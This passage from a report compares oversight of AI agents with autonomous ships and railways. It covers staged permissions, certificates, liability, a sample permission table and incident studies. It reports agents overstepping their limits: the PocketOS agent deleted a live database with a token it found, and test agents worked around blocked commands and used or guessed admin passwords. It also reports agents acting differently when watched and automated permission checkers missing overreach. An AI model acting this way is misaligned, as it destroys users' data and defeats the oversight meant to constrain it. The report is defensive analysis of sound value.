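Evidence from real work would be better, and it can be collected with little risk of damage during a stage in which a person approves every action. But the approval step may itself change how the agent behaves. An agent that has learned that a person will check each payment could be more careful than one that has learned nobody will.

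A company could reduce this problem by changing the supervision gradually and without telling the agent. For example, it could let a random 5% of small refunds go through immediately and review them all the same evening. If the agent makes more mistakes in those cases than in the ones awaiting approval, the earlier record was misleading. The refunds have to be small enough for the company to absorb the losses, so the method can't show how the agent would behave when the stakes are high.

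The evidence used to justify reducing supervision is the part of transport assurance that transfers least well to AI agents. More trials reduce uncertainty from chance, but they don't correct for differences between tests and real use. Agents therefore still need limits enforced outside the model, even after a long run of good results.

### What outside assessors can establish

Anthropic's report illustrates what developers use instead of failure rates. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that a severe, pervasive tendency to pursue unintended aims is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Evidence for the second claim includes experience with earlier models, how the new ones were trained, and tests of their behaviour. The report also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm in many cases.

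This resembles the design analysis that railways use, but its conclusions are verbal judgements such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Nobody can yet turn these into a failure rate per hour, so an assessor has to judge the argument as a whole.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to do so. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning aims that a model's developer didn't intend.

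For anyone setting permissions, the reason a model was judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. If it was judged safe because it can't do much harm, that judgment doesn't apply to a more capable successor. Similarly, approving a ship because its engine is too weak to cause a serious collision would not justify approving it with a larger engine. A permission based on this kind of evidence should end when the model changes.

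The review also shows how much an assessment depends on the assessor's access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic announced closer access for outside evaluators, the reviewers expected different terms in future.

Giving an assessor more access doesn't necessarily let the public check more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. That concern is legitimate, but without the evidence, readers have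 to trust METR's judgement.

An outside assessor can still disagree in public, which is valuable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company using an agent can't reproduce this work and doesn't need to, but it should ask whether an outsider has examined the model, which version they examined, what access they had, and who could edit the findings.

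These reviews concern catastrophic risks from a developer's models, so a company needs its own trials to find out whether an agent will refund the right customer.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers of agents. Each certificate would describe an agent's behavior to other developers and other agents. The researchers suggest using the certificates to assess risks and to design systems in which several agents work together. For example, a company's purchasing agent might accept orders only from agents certified to ask a person before spending money.

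Certifying agents is useful because most buyers can't test an agent properly themselves. But a certificate that gives only one of the five user roles would have the same problem as agent grades. A Level 4 agent contacts its user before consequential actions, but a buyer wouldn't know which actions count as consequential. The certificate also wouldn't cover the access the buyer later gives the agent.

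Ship certificates suggest a better format. A ship's safety certificate comes with a record of its functions, limits, fallback states and approved remote operations centres. Each centre also needs its own certificate for every ship it operates, so certification covers the people and equipment supervising the ship as well as the ship itself. An agent's certificate could similarly name the model version, the tools, the tests and the supervision they assumed. It would be invalid for a buyer who connected more tools or removed the supervisor.

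An AI agent's developer could certify it and knows the most about it, but also has the strongest interest in a good result. A government could also do so and can refuse permission, but it may lack specialists. In shipping, governments can issue certificates themselves or draw on outside expertise by recognising other organisations, such as classification societies, to issue them. Assessors of AI agents could work in the same way, provided a public body could withdraw recognition from those that did careless work. Without that threat, developers could look for the most lenient assessor.

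Specialists in the agent's field should also take part, because an expert on language models may not recognise a dangerous prescription. A physician would still need that expert's help, since physicians may not know how easily an update can change a model's behaviour. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has to work with the agency that regulates the industry to approve a pilot.

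A certificate also needs to state what it doesn't guarantee. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreements are 12-month tests under temporarily relaxed rules, and the office states that they are not endorsements of a company's technology. A buyer who saw only "approved by the state" might think the testing was already finished.

For now, certificates would be most credible for narrow, checkable claims, such as "this version can't send a payment without approval from the payment system". A general certificate of trustworthiness would need evidence that even assessors with unusual access don't yet have.

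### Taking permissions back

Some ship certificates lapse automatically if the owner misses a required survey, an inspector doesn't endorse them, or the ship moves to another country's flag. Automatic expiry is also a good default for AI agents' permissions, because a busy manager may never get round to cancelling them. If nobody completes the monthly review, the agent should go back to asking for approval.

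If a remote operations centre loses its certificate for one ship, the government should review the effect on that ship's safety certificate and on the certificates it has issued to the centre for other ships. Similarly, if a supervisor leaves or a monitoring program fails, a company should review every agent that depended on that supervisor or program.

Utah keeps a broader power over the Doctronic pilot. The company reports monthly, and the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. This general power is necessary for problems nobody foresaw. Written triggers also help, because a general power is slow to use and whoever holds it may be reluctant to admit that the original approval was a mistake.

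Some events should suspend a permission immediately, such as an agent getting around a restriction or taking an irreversible action without authority. One case is enough, because it shows a safeguard the company relied on doesn't work. Ordinary mistakes should suspend a permission only when they exceed a set threshold, since even a good agent will make a few.

Suppose a company accepts an error rate of 1% and checks 100 random refunds a week. It restores human approval if it finds four or more errors in one week. An agent with a true error rate of 1% will reach that number by chance about once a year, which is tolerable. If the rate rises to 5%, the company has a 74% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance within two. A threshold of two errors would catch the change sooner, but it would also restore human approval for an agent with a 1% rate in about one week out of four.

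An agent that loses a permission should need new evidence to get it back. If it loses its refund permission after an update, the 500 good refunds it made before the update don't show that the fault is gone. The company should correct the cause, add the failed cases to its tests, and return the agent to an earlier stage. It should also keep enough staff who can issue refunds by hand. Otherwise, it may leave a bad permission in place because nobody else can do the work.

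## Who is responsible when no one is on board

Someone must have the authority to restart a stopped system or withdraw its permissions. On a ship, that person is the master. International shipping rules give the master and crew many duties that assume both are on board. For example, the master's duty to help people in distress is hard to apply to a ship with no one on board until someone has decided who its master is. The IMO therefore listed the meaning of "master", "crew" and "remote operator" among its high-priority issues when it finished its scoping exercise in 2021.

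Three IMO committees set up a joint working group to deal with such questions. In April 2023, the group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy, according to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. The group postponed discussing the crew, whose roles might depend on how governments defined the master's.

### One master at a time

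The MASS Code in the IMO report keeps a human master in every mode of operation. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation and should have the means to intervene. The master may work on the ship or in a remote operations centre, but has to be on board if anyone else is. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time.

A ship therefore has a responsible person even when software performs every navigation function. More automation may change where the master works and how many people help, but the ship still has a master.

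Under the code, the master should also receive the ship's alerts at all times and be able to take control in an emergency. The owner's safety procedures should preserve the master's "overriding authority", which in shipping means the right to make the final decision on safety, even against the owner's commercial wishes.

An autonomous ship may have to rescue people from the sea, and the code calls for safe accommodation for them and a way to contact the remote operations centre. Read literally, the rule on when the master must be on board would also require the master to be on the ship as soon as it picked up a survivor, which is impossible in mid-ocean. The rule has no exception for rescues, probably because its drafters were thinking of planned crews.

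Command and control can belong to different people. A remote operator may steer while the master, on board, remains responsible for the ship. The code has separate rules for handing over each. Before taking command at a remote centre, a new master should have enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. A transfer of control should pass on all the necessary information and keep control in exactly one place throughout. It also has to work when the first centre has failed and its staff may be unable to explain anything.

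A company could hand over an AI agent in much the same way. If the employee responsible for an invoicing agent goes on holiday, the colleague taking over needs to see which payments are in progress, which approvals are waiting and what has recently gone wrong, and then accept the job. Until then, the first employee should remain responsible, even if an email has already named the colleague. If nobody accepts, the agent should pause.

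It is less clear whether one master may command several ships. The 2023 working group accepted the idea "under certain conditions" and left the conditions for later. The code's chapter on staffing neither repeats this nor rules it out. Since a master has to be on any ship that has people on board, the arrangement would presumably work only for ships with no one on board.

### The remote operator's legal status

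A master ashore may do the same job as one at sea without having the same legal status. In June 2023, the IMO's safety committee noted the position that STCW, the convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, applies to seafarers on board an autonomous ship but not to masters and operators at a remote centre (MarineLink, *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping*, 2023).

The MASS Code fills part of this gap but leaves much to each government. Remote operators should be at least as well qualified as the convention requires and have extra training in remote operation. A government may treat the centre as an extension of the ship's bridge, so that the convention's watchkeeping rules can apply there. It may also count time spent operating ships remotely as sea service when an operator renews a certificate.

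Work on the wider legal questions is at an earlier stage. The *LEG 113 meeting summary* from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that in April 2026 the IMO's legal committee updated its plan for autonomous ships but thought it was too early to set up a working group.

The code bases qualifications on the work rather than where it is done, which is a useful approach for AI agents. Someone who approves an agent's payments should know as much about payments as the person who used to make them, even if the new job is reading a screen and clicking a button.

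### A railway without a master

Unattended trains have no equivalent of the master. Controllers and other authorised staff make decisions such as when to withdraw a faulty train, and the company that operates the railway has to make the whole system safe. Duties therefore belong to roles, and a controller may deal with many trains without commanding any of them.

This works well when the company can plan the decisions in advance, but a problem can arise that neither role covers. In the Kuala Lumpur collision, the driver and the controllers both made mistakes. A single person in charge of that stretch of track might have seen that the passenger train's departure depended on where the other train was.

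A company that uses AI agents could combine the two approaches. It could divide routine decisions by role, as a railway does, and name one person to handle anything no role covers.

### Acting, supervising and being liable

The party that acts, the party that supervises and the party that is liable if something goes wrong can all be different, so a grade may not identify all three. Even the responsibility of a ship's master for safe operation doesn't determine who pays after a collision.

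CMI (2025), a report from an international association of maritime lawyers, discusses collisions under a 1910 convention that divides losses between ships according to fault. According to the report, applying the convention poses no particular difficulty as long as an autonomous ship counts as a "vessel". The report also records a suggestion that owners who profit from doing without crews should face stricter liability, and the reply that these ships are very expensive and that a shortage of seafarers may force owners to use them.

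The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely adopts the Law Commissions' proposal that the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, should be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user could still be breaking the law. It can continue after the user takes over, unless the offence also results from the user driving less carefully than a competent driver would.

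The company that puts the car forward for authorisation is responsible for how it drives, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* adds that this company may be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership between them.

Vehicles with no user-in-charge will need a licensed operator, and the Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. The law therefore still requires someone to be responsible, although that may be an organisation. Carrilho reports that the government is aiming for full implementation in 2027, so the arrangement has had little practical testing.

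| System | Who acts | Who supervises | Who is responsible for safe operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship navigating itself with nobody on board | Software | Remote operator or master ashore | The master |
| Unattended (GoA4) train | Technical system | Control-centre staff | The railway company |
| Authorised car driving itself with a user-in-charge | Driving feature | Nobody has to watch the road | The company that put it forward |

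A machine acts in all three cases, but responsibility belongs to an individual, an operating company or a company that may have built the machine. A grade that records only how much the machine does doesn't show which of them is responsible.

### Whether liability should follow autonomy

Some researchers want to use the Act as a model for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy: Liability in the age of AI Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes a scale of autonomy to help lawyers decide who is liable and uses the Act as its case study. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) develops the paper into a policy brief.

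*Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on autonomous vehicles, gives the usual argument for shifting liability as automation increases. At driving Levels 4 and 5, the user isn't expected to intervene, so most of the burden falls on manufacturers and programmers. In *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues ask a more general question about agents: "Who is best able to prevent harms?" As an agent does more by itself, its user has fewer chances to prevent harm, while the developer still controls how the model behaves.

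This argument is convincing when a developer sells a finished agent with fixed tools and limits, but much weaker when the customer chooses the tools and limits. Suppose a company switches off every approval request in its coding agent. The agent is now more autonomous, but only because the company removed a safeguard. If liability depended on the level of autonomy, the developer would become liable for the company's decision.

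The Act largely avoids this problem because it doesn't base liability on a numbered level. The authorisation identifies each self-driving feature, whether it needs a user-in-charge, and where and when it may drive, according to *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers. The company accepting responsibility therefore knows what it will be responsible for, whereas an AI agent's developer may not know that a customer has connected the agent to its payroll.

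Liability for an agent should depend more on whose decision caused the harm than on the agent's level of autonomy. Suppose an agent refunds $5,000 to a fraudster. If the company had set a $500 limit and the payment software ignored it, the software's supplier is most responsible. If the company had set the limit at $5,000, the company is. If the developer had promised that the agent would ignore instructions hidden in customers' emails, but it obeyed one, the developer may be at fault. The agent's level of autonomy could be the same in all three cases.

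Even when the liable party is clear, the law has to decide what a victim must prove. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* treats this as a separate question, with possible standards ranging from strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness, to intentional wrongdoing. Under ordinary product liability, as *Mind the Gaps* explains, a victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. An agent that misreads a vague instruction may cause damage without having an obvious defect.

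Good records make fault easier to establish. The MASS Code calls for data that can reconstruct automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days, and for software that investigators can trace to the organisations responsible for it. An agent's records should include the model version, the permissions in force, who set them and what any approver saw. Thirty days would often be too short a time to keep them, because a company may not discover a wrong payment until its annual audit.

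In a working paper on agents and accountability, Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a traffic-light system for authorising tasks in stages according to their risk. They also propose a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Under such a list, a company might be allowed to have an agent draft a contract but not sign it.

### Agents with several users or agents of their own

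An agent may start other agents to do parts of its work. If it starts five, and each of those starts five more, there will be 31 agents, though perhaps no one decided to use more than one.

The one-master rule transfers well to agents. Every agent should have one named person responsible for it at any time, and any agent it starts should have the same person unless someone else accepts the job. A new agent shouldn't have permissions that the first one lacks. The agents should also share a single set of limits, because 31 agents with separate daily spending caps of $500 could spend $15,500 a day. Stopping the first agent should stop the others.

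When an agent has several users, two people can end up in control of it at once. For example, one salesperson might tell it to send a customer a quote while another tells it to wait. The company should decide in advance whose instruction counts for each task, and users should be able to see who is in charge. Only one person should be able to change the agent's permissions, even if many people can ask it to do things. The agent should also use the access rights of whoever made the request. Otherwise, a junior employee could use it to get a file that only a director may open.

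When agents from two companies deal with each other, no single person can be in charge of both. The nearest case in shipping is a remote centre run by a separate company. The MASS Code requires the company operating the ship to document how it divides tasks with the centre. Two companies whose agents trade with each other could similarly agree on who will stop a transaction, who will correct an error and who will pay for it.

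### A safety lead for a team of agents

Making a person responsible for a team of agents doesn't ensure that any agent will check the finished work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In each team, a project manager divided a programming task among eight coders, who couldn't message each other.

One task was to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In a test group of 100, treating just 27 of the 28 sepsis patients and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how far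 to put safety ahead of cost.

The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that is safe at one task will be safe at another.

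In the most effective arrangements, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. The share of sepsis cases caught rose by an estimated 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. Naming a lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models, so the combination was more reliable. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

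The lead seems to have helped by making sure somebody checked the finished software. Ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to test it, discover the harm and try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the lead's estimated benefit fell from 26 points to six. However, the behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task, and the researchers relied on another language model to identify them from transcripts. The study also covered only one developer's models.

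Making one agent the safety lead makes it clear which agent checks the whole system. But an agent can't be sued or dismissed, so the company still needs a person who is responsible for that agent.

### When a named person only takes the blame

A company could name someone as responsible for an agent without giving them any real power over it. After an accident, that person would take the blame, but its cause would remain. At Fort Totten, for example, blaming the driver would not have repaired the faulty track circuit.

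The MASS Code reduces this risk by calling for the master to have alerts, time and a means to intervene. But the equipment depends largely on the owner, and the master is formally responsible "at all times", even if that equipment is poor. The UK's approach to cars is fairer to the individual, because it removes criminal liability for driving that the person wasn't doing.

Two of the less successful arrangements in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues failed to close the gap in the sepsis task. In one, every coder was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and was told to fix any problem. In the other, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who was responsible for deciding what to do but could only read the team's files. These results suggest that responsibility works best when one agent has both the duty and the power to act. But the manager also relied on the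 coders to notice problems, and could presumably have told one of them to fix them. A safety lead with the same duties but no ability to edit files would better test how much power matters.

Giving the named person more power therefore answers the objection better than naming nobody. Someone who expects to answer for an agent has a strong reason to ask for better alerts or a lower spending limit. They must be able to refuse the job until these are in place, and to suspend the agent without asking a manager whose sales targets depend on it.

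A company can test whether the person named as responsible for an agent can stop it by asking them to do so without warning during normal operations. If they first have to get a password from another team, the company should give them access or name someone who already has it.

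## A permission table for one AI agent

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent reads fault reports, writes fixes, tests them and helps release them. The table below sets the agent's permissions function by function, as the rail and ship documents do, and separates the person or program that acts from the one that supervises. The table is an example made for this report, not an existing standard, and another company would need different numbers.

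The first half covers who does the work and within what limits.

| Function | Who acts | Who supervises | Limits | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code and reports | Agent alone | Security engineer checks the log weekly | Read-only account, with no passwords, keys or customer records in reach | Lead engineer |
| Write code on a separate branch | Agent alone | Reviewer looks every 10 minutes | Its own branch, 500 changed lines per task | Lead engineer |
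| Run tests | Agent alone | Reviewer looks every 10 minutes | Isolated environment with invented data, $20 of computing a day | Lead engineer |
| Merge changes into the main version | Agent, after approval | An engineer reads every change | All tests passed, no changes to release or permission settings | Lead engineer |
| Deploy to live systems | Agent, after approval | Engineer on duty approves and watches each release | One release at a time, to 5% of customers for the first hour | Operations manager |
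| Change or delete live data | Separate program, after approval (agent only drafts the command) | Database manager approves the exact command | 100 records per command, with a tested backup less than 24 hours old in an account the agent can't reach | Database manager |
| Send messages outside the company | Support employee (agent only drafts) | The same employee reads each draft | One recipient, no attachments | Support manager |
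| Detect and handle its own failures | Agent and a separate monitoring program | Engineer on duty receives every alert | One retry of a harmless step, no new passwords or permissions, no restart after an unexplained failure | Operations manager |

The second half covers what happens when something goes wrong, and what would justify giving the agent more freedom.

| Function | Fallback state | Can anyone undo it? | Next stage and the evidence for it |
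|---|---|---|---|
| Read code and reports | Close the connection | No, if private information gets out | A new source of reports, once its owner has checked it for passwords and customer data |
| Write code on a separate branch | Save the branch and stop | Yes, by discarding the branch | 1,000 lines per task, after 100 tasks with no unrelated edits |
| Run tests | End the tests | Yes, by rebuilding the environment, but the money is gone | $50 a day, after a month with no attempts to reach live systems |
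| Merge changes into the main version | Leave the change on its branch | Usually, by reversing the merge | Merge small changes alone, after 300 small merges with no serious error |
| Deploy to live systems | Put the previous version back | The software, yes; lost orders, no | Start releases alone, after 300 with no serious error |
| Change or delete live data | Cancel the command | Only back to the last backup | None: approval stays |
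| Send messages outside the company | Keep the draft | No | Send ten standard replies alone, after 300 drafts with no serious error |
| Detect and handle its own failures | Monitoring program ends the agent's processes and revokes its passwords | Stopping, yes; half-finished work needs checking | Three retries, after the agent stops correctly in all of 60 planted failures |

A serious error here is one that would lose data, expose private information or stop customers from ordering. It counts even if an engineer catches it at the approval step, because the agent would have made it without that check. The lead engineer is also responsible for the agent as a whole and must approve any action that no row covers.

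At least one real system sets permissions in a similar way. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help researchers run scientific computing jobs. The agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a change there could alter their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

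### Writing the limits

The limits need to be explicit, even when a second AI model checks the agent's actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic permission checkers of three coding agents on jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In 132 of 143 such actions, the rule the agent broke appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits.

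When the researchers added a sentence stating whose files, which environment and which project the request covered, the checkers missed far fewer of the same actions (8% to 26%) and blocked fewer legitimate ones. The agents then repeated 384 tasks with the added sentence and proposed no actions outside their authority. The sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so a company that has to write its own rules will probably do somewhat worse. Even with perfect rules, the checkers let some bad actions through, so the shop's most important limits belong in its accounts and payment systems.

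A limit should also name the result it prevents, not just one command. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small AI models database tasks with hidden hazards. In one task, the agent had to free up disk space using an account that couldn't remove or empty whole tables. In 14 of 72 trials on two common database systems, after that restriction blocked it, the agent deleted rows from the same table instead. A permission entry of "can't drop tables" would have been accurate in those trials but wouldn't have protected the data.

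The evidence column counts results, not how often people clicked "approve". Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue.

### How much happens between two looks

If the agent acts every four seconds and a reviewer checks every ten minutes, the agent takes 150 actions between checks (600 ÷ 4). After a mistake at a random moment, an average of five minutes, or 75 actions, passes before the reviewer could notice it. The takeover-time condition therefore fails for any harm that happens within a few minutes.

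This is acceptable for three functions. If all 150 actions are bad edits on a separate branch, the reviewer discards the branch and the shop loses ten minutes of work. Bad tests waste at most $20 a day. Reading is acceptable only because the agent can't reach private information and can't send anything out without a person. If the shop connected its customer database to the reports, 150 unwatched reads could be a serious breach.

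The agent needs approval before it merges, deploys, changes live data or sends messages. Without that rule, it could email 150 customers before the reviewer next checks its work, or change 15,000 records with 150 commands that each change 100. Checking more often wouldn't help much, because even a reviewer who checked every 40 seconds would let ten actions through between checks and have no time for other work.

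For handling its own failures, the agent may stop without approval, but only a person may restart it after an unexplained failure.

An agent can also make far more changes than it takes actions. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At one action every four seconds, an agent would take about 26 actions in that time. The shop therefore sets its limits in records, lines and dollars.

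Requiring people to approve every action would be impractical. The agent takes 7,200 actions in an eight-hour day, and approving each one in ten seconds would take 20 hours. Suppose the table instead requires approval each day for 15 merges at ten minutes each, one release at 30 minutes, two data changes at ten minutes each and seven messages at two minutes each. People would then spend a little over three and a half hours a day on approvals. The ship code's task allocation summary is meant for totals like this.

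### Moving one function up a stage

Most of the approval time goes on merges, so the shop might start there. Ten of the 15 daily merges are small, which means they change fewer than 50 lines and don't touch payments or logins. After 30 working days, engineers have approved 300 small merges and found no serious errors. By the 3/n calculation, the agent's serious error rate on small merges could still be as high as 1%, or one every two weeks. It could be higher if the engineers missed any serious errors.

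The shop lets the agent merge small changes alone, and an engineer reads all of them that afternoon. The shop can accept this because a merge doesn't reach customers by itself and is usually easy to reverse. The agent no longer has to wait, and the engineer gets ten fewer interruptions.

The new permission needs a limit on merges. When a person had to approve each merge, the agent could go no faster than that person. Now it could merge 150 changes between human checks, so the code repository should reject any merges beyond ten a day.

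It also changes what a release approval means. The engineer on duty used to know that a colleague had read everything in a release, but a release at noon could now include code that nobody has read. The shop therefore has to add a limit to the deployment row that bars releases from including any merge still waiting for review. Otherwise, moving one function up a stage would weaken the supervision of another.

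### What lapses when the model changes

Two months later, the agent's supplier replaces its model. Permissions that depend on the old model's record should lapse, while those that depend on limits outside the model can stay.

| Function | At first | After 300 clean small merges | After the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, write on a branch, run tests | Alone | Alone | Alone, once someone has tested the limits again |
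| Merge small changes | With approval | Alone | With approval |
| Merge other changes | With approval | With approval | With approval |
| Deploy, change live data, send messages | With approval | With approval | With approval |
| Handle its own failures | One retry | One retry | One retry |

The agent loses only its permission to merge small changes on its own, but its progress towards other stages also resets. If support staff had approved 180 of the 300 drafts needed for standard replies, the count returns to zero. The isolated test environment needs another check because a more capable model might find a way out that the old one missed. For a minor update, running the new version on old cases might be enough to keep the merge permission.

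In the tests by Kaya and colleagues, four models did the same tasks with the same default access, but the share of trials in which protected data was permanently lost varied widely, from 3.0% to 16.8%. A newer and larger model in one family lost data about as often as the family's smaller models. All four were small models that run on a laptop, so these percentages are weak evidence about the leading agents, but they are a reason not to assume that a new model is as safe as the old one.

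If the shop used a second model to approve actions, replacing that model would count as a change of supervisor. Yang and colleagues swapped each product's checker for a stronger model from the same company. Two of the checkers missed slightly more bad actions than before. The third missed one of 24, down from ten, but only because it refused to judge the cases it received for closer review and the product treated those refusals as blocks. It also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

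### One label or 56 entries

On the scale by Feng and colleagues, this agent would be at about Level 4 (approver) before it got permission to merge alone, while it had that permission, and after it lost it. A manager who saw only the label would know that somebody has to be available to approve things, but not which things, who approves them, how much damage one mistake can do, or whether there is a backup.

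The table's separate rows also make it easy to overlook how functions affect each other, as the release problem showed. The table doesn't rank one agent against another, so a director may want a label as well.

Keeping the table current takes a lot of time. Eight functions with seven entries each make 56 entries. If checking one takes ten minutes, a full review takes more than nine hours, and reviewing 20 such agents four times a year takes about 750 hours. Someone could update one label for each of the 20 agents in an afternoon. The shop could save time by having software read the limits from its account settings, so that people check only what has changed. Otherwise some entries will go out of date, and a precise but wrong entry may mislead people more than a vague label.

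Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, propose an even fuller record for lasting weaknesses in an agent's setup. It would list an owner, the date of the last check, an expiry date for any exception and proof that a fix works. They describe a team whose coding agents ran without approvals and could reach live databases. Two agents deleted tables from those databases during ordinary debugging. The tables were temporary, so no data of value was lost, but the setup would not have protected an important table either. Salomon and colleagues work for a security company and describe the team anonymously, so the case shows only that this can happen. A permission table could have revealed the weakness before either deletion, while a record of harmful incidents would have omitted it because nobody was harmed.

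*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* provides the strongest evidence against relying on a table. Participants who set standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve each action. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

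The participants weren't software professionals, and their rules covered broad categories such as "delete something". Engineers with narrower rules might do better. But half the rows in the shop's table depend on approval, so those rows need limits that reject the worst requests before anyone sees them.

### The deletion at PocketOS

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) reports data loss in 31.1% of the 547 coding-agent incidents it analyses. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so this figure isn't the chance that an agent will lose data. One incident from April 2026 is unusually well documented because both companies involved published accounts of it.

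PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses, and Railway hosted its database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident from the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token (a kind of password for software) that it found in an unrelated file. The single command it sent to Railway deleted the live database within nine seconds.

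PocketOS kept its regular backups on the same volume, and its most recent copy elsewhere was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane wrote before the recovery and had already contacted lawyers, while Railway had a product to defend. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a token with less access. But both say the agent found a token with access to the whole account and that Railway carried out the deletion immediately.

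In the shop's table, the entry that would have prevented the harm is in the row that looks safest, reading code and reports. It keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's reach, so the agent couldn't have found the token it needed to send the command. The more obvious protection is the entry that stops the agent from changing live data itself, but that entry might have failed here because the agent didn't use its own account.

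The row on handling failures also applies, since it requires an agent to stop after a failed login and not look for another password. However, PocketOS's agent broke its written rules against destructive commands. Searching for other passwords is not unusual either. When Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in a database, agents with restricted accounts came across it in 106 trials and used it in 24. In a task designed to test this, the agents never saw the password but guessed at administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials.

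A backup in a separate account would have made the deletion much less harmful, though it wouldn't have prevented it. Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with two earlier incidents, one involving a user of the coding platform Replit in 2025 and one at DataTalks.Club in 2026. In all three, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was recovered from somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

The table would still have missed several things. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete storage, so he could have filled in every row honestly and still been wrong. A company can check for this kind of error by creating a worthless storage volume and trying to delete it with every token the agent can read.

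The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the confusion is plausible, and it would have put the action in the wrong row of the table. Kaya and colleagues ran a staging clean-up against live data, and none of the combinations of account permissions and command filters they tried stopped it. The live systems therefore need separate accounts, so that protecting them doesn't depend on the agent knowing which environment it is working in.

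The "undo" entry could also have been wrong. Users had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect at once. Someone who had seen only the website would have written "yes, for 48 hours". Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Finally, the table has no column for people outside the company, such as the rental businesses and their customers. This omission is common. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents, mostly about agents. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, but only two clearly described how to repair the effects of an action, and only one how an affected person could challenge it. A company could add a column for who outside the company might be harmed and who will contact them. To do this, PocketOS would have needed to keep a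 list of customers' phone numbers outside the database.
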